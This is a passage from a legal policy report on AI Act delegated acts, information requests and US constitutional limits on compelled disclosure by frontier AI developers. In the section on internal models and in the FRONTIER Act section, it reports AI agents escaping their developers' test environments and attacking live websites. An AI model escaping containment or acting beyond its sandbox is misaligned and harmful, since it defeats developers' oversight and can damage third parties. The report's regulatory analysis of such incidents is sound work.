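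A recital, part of the Act's official explanation, describes both lists as a "minimal set of elements" that the Commission should be able to amend as technology develops, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The AI Office could therefore argue that a provider's documentation was inadequate even if it covered every item. But the Act gives little indication of what else the documentation should contain, so the argument would be hard to win without an amendment to the lists.

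### How the Commission can add an item

Under Article 53, the Commission can adopt delegated acts to amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". It can also adopt them to specify how providers should measure and calculate what they report under Annex XI, especially computing power and energy use, so that the results are comparable and verifiable.

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting the act, then notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. Both bodies have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If the Commission gave notice on 1 February 2027, a new item could take effect in early May, or in early August after an extension. It could take effect sooner if both bodies said they wouldn't object.

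Parliament can object by a majority of all its members, and the Council can object by a qualified majority. Neither needs the other's agreement or a president's signature. The US Congress can't give one of its houses a similar veto, because the Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation doesn't affect delegated acts already in force, so any item they had added to the annex would remain there.

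As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted or proposed a delegated act on either annex. The EU's digital simplification package, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and left Article 53 unchanged. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

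The Omnibus added new delegated powers elsewhere in the Act. One requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which duties for certain high-risk systems can be limited because other EU laws already provide equivalent protection (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Delegated acts can therefore reduce duties as well as add them. The power to "amend" Annexes XI and XII presumably also lets the Commission remove items.

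### Essential and non-essential elements

Any addition must also comply with Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which limits delegated acts to "non-essential elements" of a law and leaves the essential elements to the legislature alone. The article requires the legislature to explicitly define the delegation's objectives, content, scope and duration.

The leading judgment on that distinction is *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Council had the power to add border surveillance measures, and used it to adopt rules on intercepting ships and rescuing people during sea operations under Frontex, the EU's border agency. The case note *Where human rights meet administrative law* explains that the Court annulled the Council's decision because these rules involved important political choices,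 but kept it in effect until new rules could replace it.

According to EU Law Live, the Court understood political choices as those that require weighing conflicting interests. The Court also considered how far the border guards' powers could interfere with fundamental rights. Whether an element is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, so the legislature can't make an element non-essential merely by putting it in an annex and calling it amendable.

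That case concerned an older type of delegated power, but the Court has applied the same idea to Article 290. Chamon (2018), in *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU*, lists several later cases, most of them disputes between EU institutions. One case particularly relevant to Article 53 concerned the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure fund. The Commission used its power to "detail" funding priorities to insert a new part into an annex. In 2016 the Court annulled the measure because a power to detail a law doesn't include amending its text. The Commission therefore couldn't use its power to "detail" measurement methods to add an item to Annex XI, but it could use its separate power to amend the annex.

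Companies can also challenge delegated acts in court. The vacuum cleaner manufacturer Dyson challenged a delegated regulation on energy labels because it based the test on a cleaner with an empty dust container, even though the law behind the regulation required information about energy consumption during use. In 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the regulation because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of that law.

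If an act stays within the delegation, judges give the Commission considerable freedom. In *Autriche c. Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union dismissed Austria's challenge to a delegated act that lets some nuclear and gas projects count as sustainable investments. The court reviews such complex judgments only for factual mistakes, manifest errors and misuse of power.

A new documentation item would probably be non-essential, because the legislature has already decided that providers must document how they develop and test their models and that officials must keep the documents confidential. Adding an item also interferes with a company's rights far less than a power to board its ship. A duty to publish full test results or hire an outside auditor would be much more likely to count as essential, because the Commission would have to weigh safety against security, secrecy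 and cost.

### Requests to individual providers

The Commission can also request information without changing the list. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can ask a provider for its existing documentation or for "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. Parliament and the Council cannot object to the request.

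The Act's panel of independent scientific experts can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, which includes warning the AI Office about systemic risks. This route may be broader, because the panel doesn't have to be checking whether a particular provider has complied.

A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The largest penalty under New York's RAISE Act is $3 million per violation.

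The AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and used them that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents providers before the office.

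One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office can evidently use a power over individual providers to question a large part of the industry at once.

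### Do the rules reach models inside the company?

Shortly before the AI Office gained its powers, OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the Commission about their escaped agents, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission was investigating both companies. The AI Office had sent them requests for information about the incidents.

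The investigation has exposed a disagreement about the Act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

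The official's reading makes practical sense, though the Act's text offers little support for it. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. That doesn't describe an accident, even one in which an agent attacks live websites. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release.

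The Commission may have a better argument when a developer relies on an unreleased model for its work. The Commission's guidance, as summarized in its *General FAQ*, extends the rules to models used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that does most of the development work on the next public release might qualify, although the developer could argue that research isn't part of providing the product.

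### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more detailed than the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Companies that accept the Code's safety chapter commit to writing a safety and security framework and giving the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe its evaluations, its safeguards and the role of outside evaluators. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to write a report like this. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, from two days for a major disruption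 of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

Official interpretation can add further detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets this voluntary text using the usual methods for EU law and turns one measure into a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but a company that ignored it might have to explain why to the AI Office.

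Signing the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that don't sign must demonstrate it by other adequate means. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects non-signatories to comply with all three of the Code's chapters in another way. If the office insists on this, the Code becomes a benchmark for every provider. A company that refused to sign could object that the Act requires it to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with every commitment in the Code.

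### The example filing by each route

The Code currently comes closest to producing the example filing. In its model report, a company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A developer whose model carried out much of its research would have to discuss this, but wouldn't have to give a percentage. For the most capable models, a company must normally update the report every six months. A revised Code could include a requirement to report the percentage each quarter, but only companies that accepted the revision would be committed to providing it.

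Article 91 would be the fastest way to obtain the figure. The AI Office could tell a provider of a systemic-risk model that it needed the figure to check the company's risk assessment, since Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. That would probably justify a single request. A developer might object that it had never calculated the share, but "additional information" seems to cover more than documents the company already has.

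Sending the same request to every large developer each quarter would be riskier. Article 91 doesn't limit the number of requests, but each must be necessary for its stated purpose. A court might decide that by repeating identical requests indefinitely, the Commission had created a new general duty without giving Parliament and the Council their chance to object.

A delegated act would have a firmer basis for a general requirement. The Commission could add an item to Annex XI on the share of the work on each model done by other AI models. Automated research is plainly a technological development, and the documentation must already cover training and testing. The Commission could also specify how to calculate the share, which would make companies' figures easier to compare.

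Developers would probably cite the exclusion for research before release. The Commission could answer that the duty applies only once a model is on the market and that Annex XI already requires information about how the developer made it. That answer is persuasive for released models, but it wouldn't cover research that had not yet led to a released model. A figure for each model would therefore be easier to defend than a single figure for all of a developer's research.

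The figure would be as confidential as the rest of the documentation, because Article 53, unlike New York's exemption, protects everything officials obtain under it.

A delegated act couldn't require providers to file their documentation quarterly. Article 53 requires them to keep it up to date and supply it on request. The Commission can amend the annexes but not the article. The AI Office could request the latest version every three months and get nearly the same result. A duty to file without being asked would need an amendment to Article 53, which only Parliament and the Council can adopt.

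## Free speech, trade secrets and searches: constitutional limits on compelled filings

The US Constitution limits what the government may force a company to disclose, so a regulator can lose in court even if it has clear authority to require a new filing and follows every procedural step. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech, the Fifth requires compensation when the government takes property such as trade secrets, and the Fourth prohibits unreasonable searches. A developer can also object that a duty is too vague to follow. These limits bind legislatures too, so a duty written into the RAISE Act itself would have to satisfy them.

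The first major test for AI developers is *xAI v. Bonta*, a lawsuit over California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and is separate from SB 53. The law requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must address 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. It is "not limited to" those topics, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

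xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. In its motion to block the law, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and didn't sue, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

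On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he let xAI bring the case because California hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it. But xAI also had to show that it would probably win on at least one claim, and Bernal found that it hadn't.

### How much justification a court demands

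A free-speech challenge depends heavily on the standard a court applies. There are three main ones for compelled disclosure.

| Standard | Usual subject | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable connection to its aim, without an undue burden |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
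| Strict scrutiny | Compelled messages that aren't commercial speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him mention the costs. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity, because the ban restricted more speech than saving energy required.

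In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that *Zauderer*, the mildest standard, didn't apply to a California law requiring licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap abortions. The Court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services and that abortion was a controversial subject. But it said that it wasn't questioning ordinary factual disclosures about commercial products.

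Courts disagree about whether *Zauderer* extends beyond advertising and labels. Congress had told the SEC to make companies report whether their products contained minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that companies couldn't be made to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and point-of-sale labels. It held that the requirement also failed the intermediate standard, because there was too little evidence that the statement would help. Judge Srinivasan dissented, arguing that it would be odd to protect a company's speech more in an annual report than in its advertisements. Most of the reporting rule survived because the court objected only to the compelled description, not to the duty to file.

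The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has also focused on whether a government is asking for facts or opinions. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law probably failed, because it made the companies take positions on contested political questions in the state's terms.

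### The climate rulings and the example filing

A case on California's climate-disclosure laws let the Ninth Circuit compare several kinds of corporate report. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue over $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with revenue over $500 million to publish their climate-related financial risks every two years. According to the Dispute Index, the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

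On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California collect figures on emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges treated these figures as commercial speech. California could require them under intermediate scrutiny because they gave investors accurate information and helped reduce emissions.

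The panel found the rest of the scheme likely unconstitutional under strict scrutiny. Companies would have had to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which concerned other people's conduct and would often have had to be estimated. The risk reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. California could have pursued its aims in less burdensome ways, such as encouraging voluntary reports.

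This ruling isn't final, and the trial judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions. Judge Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he thought company-wide emissions figures didn't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

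If published, the example filing would most resemble the figures that survived, because it would cover a developer's own operations in a completed quarter and wouldn't require the developer to say whether automating research was wise. A developer opposing publication could best argue that the filing resembles the rejected supplier figures. If nobody can measure the research share without heavy estimation, a published number may mislead more than it informs.

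Another problem with calling the figure commercial speech is that the example filing is meant to protect the public, including people who will never buy a model or own a share in its developer. By contrast, customers can use a summary of training data to choose between models, and investors can use emissions data to value a company. The office could also argue that automated research affects what customers and investors get, but that argument is weaker for a privately owned developer whose research hasn't yet produced a product.

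If a court decided that the disclosure wasn't commercial speech, it might apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to publish the figure. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether the requirement was narrowly tailored. The developer would argue that the office could get everything it needed from a confidential filing. The office would then need a reason to make the figure public, for example that independent researchers could check claims that its own small staff couldn't.

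Some duties already in the state laws may be more vulnerable than this number. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which are predictions about uncertain events, much like the climate-risk reports. The states can answer that the assessments concern dangers from the developer's own product and that each developer chooses its own method and thresholds. These differences are substantial, but they don't rule out a challenge.

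### xAI's speech claim on appeal

Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because customers can use the summaries to compare AI models. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence the opinions of xAI's models by exposing biased data. Bernal found no support for this in the law's text, and noted that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill.

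The judge leaned toward viewing the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the tougher *Central Hudson* standard because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries had little value or that the law required more than necessary.

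xAI appealed. In its May brief, it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026) in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that informing the public was an important government interest, as Weld (2026) reports in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Several outside groups supported California. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, argued for a relaxed standard when a transparency law promotes accurate information about commercial products. In its brief, summarized in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it also argued that AI companies control information users need as consumers and citizens. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups also urged the court to uphold the law, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI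 LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

The Center for AI and Digital Policy planned to make an argument more directly about safety. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't check this without knowing about the data. AB 2013 is an imperfect tool for this purpose because a high-level summary could name a source of scientific papers without revealing whether the developer had filtered out the dangerous ones.

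Sokhansanj writes that xAI's arguments for narrowing *Zauderer* would call into question SB 53, the RAISE Act, and ordinary financial, environmental and safety disclosures, as well as training-data disclosures. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar fears among legal experts.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court hadn't ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A win for California might not help the example filing much if the judges rely only on what customers need when choosing a product.

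The ruling also would not bind courts in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. The Second Circuit has taken a permissive view of laws that require factual disclosures. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps containing mercury, even though the labels were mainly meant to reduce pollution rather than prevent deception.

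### Why filing in confidence helps

The Ninth Circuit's drug-price ruling, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), discusses reports to regulators in detail. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain certain price increases to a state department, which publishes the reports but normally withholds trade secrets. PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade association, argued that the law compelled speech.

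Judge Koh distinguished reports to an agency from statements a company must make directly to the public. She thought a court should apply strict scrutiny to an agency report only if the report had to include something like a political or ideological statement. Under a broader rule, routine demands such as tax returns and accident reports could all face strict scrutiny unless a judge classified them as commercial speech. She didn't need to settle the point, because Oregon's law passed intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea dissented in part, arguing that the questions about pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech.

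Koh relied partly on a 2011 case from Washington, D.C., in which an investment manager challenged an SEC rule requiring quarterly reports on its holdings. The court considered only disclosure to the SEC and applied a lenient test. The example filing would also give a regulator a factual report every quarter, so the confidential version would have a good chance of surviving if a court followed this approach.

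Oregon told the judges that a drug manufacturer could answer the most disputed question with a short list such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". Manufacturers could also add anything they considered relevant, so the form didn't limit them to the state's account of drug prices. An office drafting a form on automated research could likewise accept a brief answer and leave space for the developer to explain why its figure isn't alarming.

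Confidentiality doesn't entirely remove the First Amendment problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses assess, in confidential reports, whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The example filing would be safer if developers had to report what share of experiments a model had run than if they had to judge whether automation had become excessive.

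The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about freedom of association in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its Attorney General the names and addresses of their major donors, and promised to keep them confidential. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. It held that such a demand must be narrowly tailored to an important interest, even if the state keeps the information confidential. California had rarely used the filings to begin investigations, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online.

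This decision wouldn't apply directly to a research percentage, which identifies no donors or members. It would matter more if the office asked which advocacy groups a developer funded. The decision also shows why an agency should be able to explain how it will use a confidential filing and keep it secure. That may be hard for an office that hired its first full-time employee only in September.

If the office wanted the figure to be public, it could reduce the burden on free speech by publishing the figure itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. The Court suggested that the state could instead publish the fundraisers' financial filings. But publication by the office would harm an AI developer's trade secrets just as much as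 publication on the developer's own website.

### When disclosure takes a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Trade secrets can count as property if state law protects them. In xAI's case, Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found the company's claims too abstract, because it hadn't explained what made its datasets or data-cleaning methods different from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

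The leading Supreme Court case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about test data that Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because federal law in those years guaranteed protection for the company's trade secrets. There was no taking of data submitted later, because Monsanto chose to register its products knowing how a new law allowed the agency to use and disclose that data.

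However, a state can't necessarily avoid paying compensation by announcing a disclosure duty in advance. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if that could benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston held that publication would be an unconstitutional taking. The lead opinion rejected the argument that companies had given up their secrets in exchange for permission to sell cigarettes in the state.

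Courts decide these cases with a flexible test that considers the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In *Stolfi*, PhRMA argued that publishing any trade secret under Oregon's public-interest exception would be a taking. Drug manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the state had published none of them. All three judges rejected PhRMA's claim because whether publication was a taking would vary from one secret to another. Judge Bea emphasized that Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so nobody could reasonably expect absolute protection. In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) asked whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack such expectations. AI developers have a shorter history of regulation than drug manufacturers, so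 they may have a stronger argument that they reasonably expected secrecy.

Filing the example figure in confidence would probably not be a taking, because competitors still wouldn't know it. But New York's exemption might not cover the filing, so a public-records request could later expose the figure and create a takings risk. If the office promised confidentiality and then published the figure anyway, its promise would also have created the kind of expectation that helped Monsanto's takings claim.

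A developer would have a stronger claim if the figure were published, but the developer would still have to prove that the number was valuable because it was secret. One percentage reveals much less than a list of ingredients or a training method. A developer that had told investors what share of its code its models wrote would struggle to argue that a similar figure was secret. A breakdown by project would be more sensitive, since rivals could see which kinds of research the developer had automated.

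Sokhansanj argues that xAI's claim may be stronger because AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, before the law existed. The office could reduce that risk by starting the example filing with a quarter after the rule took effect, so developers would know the conditions before they produced the information. It could also include the redaction right found in existing laws. That would weaken a takings claim considerably, although a developer that redacted the whole figure would defeat the purpose of publishing it.

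### When a recurring report becomes a search

A company can also argue that a reporting duty is an unreasonable search of its private records. The traditional test favors regulators. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier decree against them. The agency could demand the reports without suspecting a violation, as long as it had authority to ask, the demand was "not too indefinite" and the information was reasonably relevant.

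The Court later also upheld recurring reporting requirements. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it rejected the banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to rules that made them report large cash transactions to the Treasury.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is less favorable to regulators. A city ordinance let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck down the ordinance 5–4 because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. The city argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, which would have allowed easier inspections. The Court rejected that argument, noting that it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. An office could argue that the risk of catastrophe justifies adding frontier AI to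 that list, but it would be unwise to depend on that argument.

In *Airbnb v. New York City* (2019), a federal judge in Manhattan applied *Patel* to regular filings. A city law would have required home-rental platforms to submit monthly data on nearly all their short-term rentals there, including hosts' names and addresses. The judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that the platforms had a privacy interest in their customer records and that the city was demanding them in bulk, indefinitely and without any suspicion about particular hosts. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but the same court could hear a challenge to New York's AI office.

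The example filing is much closer to *Morton Salt*, because a quarterly percentage describes the company's own work, contains no customer records and takes up one line of a form. The main weakness would be the lack of an early review. A developer could raise its objections once the Attorney General sued, but penalties might grow every quarter in the meantime. The office could avoid this by letting developers take objections to an independent hearing officer and suspending penalties until the officer ruled. It should do so even for a simple figure, but this protection would be far more necessary if the office demanded the raw results of every safety test.

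Publication matters less to a search claim than to the free speech and trade secret claims. The Fourth Amendment mainly limits how the government obtains information, so if the office obtained a report lawfully, releasing it later wouldn't be a search. A search claim would be even harder to make if the developer only had to post the figure on its own website.

### Are open-ended powers more exposed?

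xAI objected that AB 2013's unfinished list left it unable to know what else it had to publish. Bernal replied that even a law with no list of factors can be clear enough, so a detailed list that isn't exhaustive probably is too. He also noted that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He left some questions for later, including whether the law treats data used for "training" differently from data used for "development".

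New York's clauses are also open-ended, but under section 1429 a developer would not have to disclose anything extra until the office specified it in a rule, whereas AB 2013 leaves companies to work out what belongs in their summaries beyond the 12 topics. The rule would give the developer a definite question to answer, and any vagueness challenge would be about the wording of that question. A delegated power can therefore give companies clearer notice than a statute that has an expressly incomplete list.

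When the government has to justify the speech it compels, an open-ended power to require disclosures is harder to defend than a specific requirement, because a legislature that lists a specific disclosure can explain why it is needed. In *Stolfi*, the judges relied on the Oregon legislature's stated aim of helping buyers negotiate drug prices, and on the common-sense view that price information would help them. California lost part of the climate case because it couldn't show that requiring companies to report their suppliers' emissions would reduce those emissions. New York's legislature made findings about transparency and catastrophic risk, but none about the share of research that models perform.

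The office would have to fill that gap itself. Section 1429 already requires the office to determine that a new requirement would facilitate safety and transparency, and it would need to support that determination with evidence. That evidence might include incident reports involving automated research, or quarterly summaries in which developers described losing track of what their models had done. A state court applying *Boreali* would use this record to decide whether the legislature had left the choice to the office. In a federal case, the question would be whether the harm was real and the filing would help.

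Adding a duty by rule rather than by statute protects the statute's other duties if a court finds the new one unconstitutional. California could lose all of SB 253 if the courts decide that its invalid part can't be separated from the rest. If the office adopted the example filing as a separate rule and a court struck down that rule, developers would still have to file every report the Act itself requires.

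## Bills in Congress, federal preemption and the dispute over delegation

Federal law can still override a state reporting duty that survives all of these constitutional challenges. Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law, but the leading proposals would give a federal agency some power over what developers disclose and take power over the same subject away from the states.

### A "narrow" power at the Commerce Department

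The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It uses the states' computing threshold but sorts developers mainly by spending. A large frontier developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A very large one has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. These tests would cover a heavily funded research company with too little revenue to count as large in New York.

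A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", and it is narrow in the sense that each power in the bill concerns a particular subject. The bill has no general power like the one in the first sentence of New York's section 1429, which lets that state's office make rules to implement the whole Act. What the Under Secretary could add therefore depends on which document is involved.

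| Document | Who owes it | What the Under Secretary could add |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Minimum requirements, which must cover the nine listed topics and could go beyond them |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | "Any additional information", by regulation |
| Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | Large developers | "Approaches, formats, and procedures" |
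| Registration statement | Large developers | Form and manner only |
| Report after each outside assessment | Very large developers | "Such additional information" as a regulation requires |

The two clauses on additional information let the Under Secretary "require" it, which avoids New York's problem with "consider". The Under Secretary must do so by regulation, so adding a question to a web form wouldn't be enough. Neither clause states a purpose, so a court would have to infer one from the rest of the bill.

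The registration section closely copies New York's section 1428, including the 5% ownership test and the three contacts, but it omits the phrase "all the information required by the office". Perhaps the congressional drafters thought those words granted a power that they didn't want to give. But they may have cut the phrase as surplus, so the omission would be weak evidence in a New York court that the phrase gives DFS such a power.

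No provision in this text clearly covers the example filing. The incident clause applies only after something has gone wrong. Outside assessments must take place at least every six months, so the Under Secretary could use them to collect a figure from the very large developers about twice a year. A quarterly figure would have to come through the internal-use summary. The word "approaches" might cover how a developer measures automated research, but the duty is still to summarize an assessment, as in New York.

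The power over frameworks is much broader than the summary suggests. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The bill's wording would allow a tenth topic, on automated research. A large developer would also have to comply with its framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary could therefore use the minimum requirements to set safety standards as well as disclosure rules, while New York's office has no comparable power.

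The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take account of better algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

The bill would close one gap in the state laws, without a regulator having to act, by counting any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, pointed to an AI system that had just escaped its developer's test environment. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Houchin said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

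In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he said it had flaws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

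The next version of the bill may differ considerably because Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also require reports and audits of developers' recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved. That comes close to writing the example filing into the statute. Trahan released a summary on 19 November but not the full text, so it isn't clear whether Congress would choose the measurements or leave them to the Under Secretary.

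### A looser grant, and a blueprint for quarterly filings

A bill from Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, would give a regulator more freedom. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, write the disclosure rules. The rules would have to cover eight items, including the sources of training data, the computing power used, and test results on risky subjects such as biological weapons.

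That list is a minimum, and the FTC could require other information to improve transparency about a model's training data, documentation, testing or operations. It would have to update the rules every year as necessary, and it could raise or lower the thresholds for users, downloads and computing power "as the Commission considers appropriate".

The FTC would still struggle to require the example filing, because the bill covers information about models that a company provides to others, and much automated research may run on models that no customer has used. A figure for each released model, like the one the European Commission could add to Annex XI, would fit the bill's scope better. The bill also lets companies redact material for security reasons but not to protect trade secrets, so the FTC could face a takings claim like the one xAI brought in California if it made the figure public.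 Beyer's bill dates from March 2026. It hasn't become law, and it too will lapse in January.

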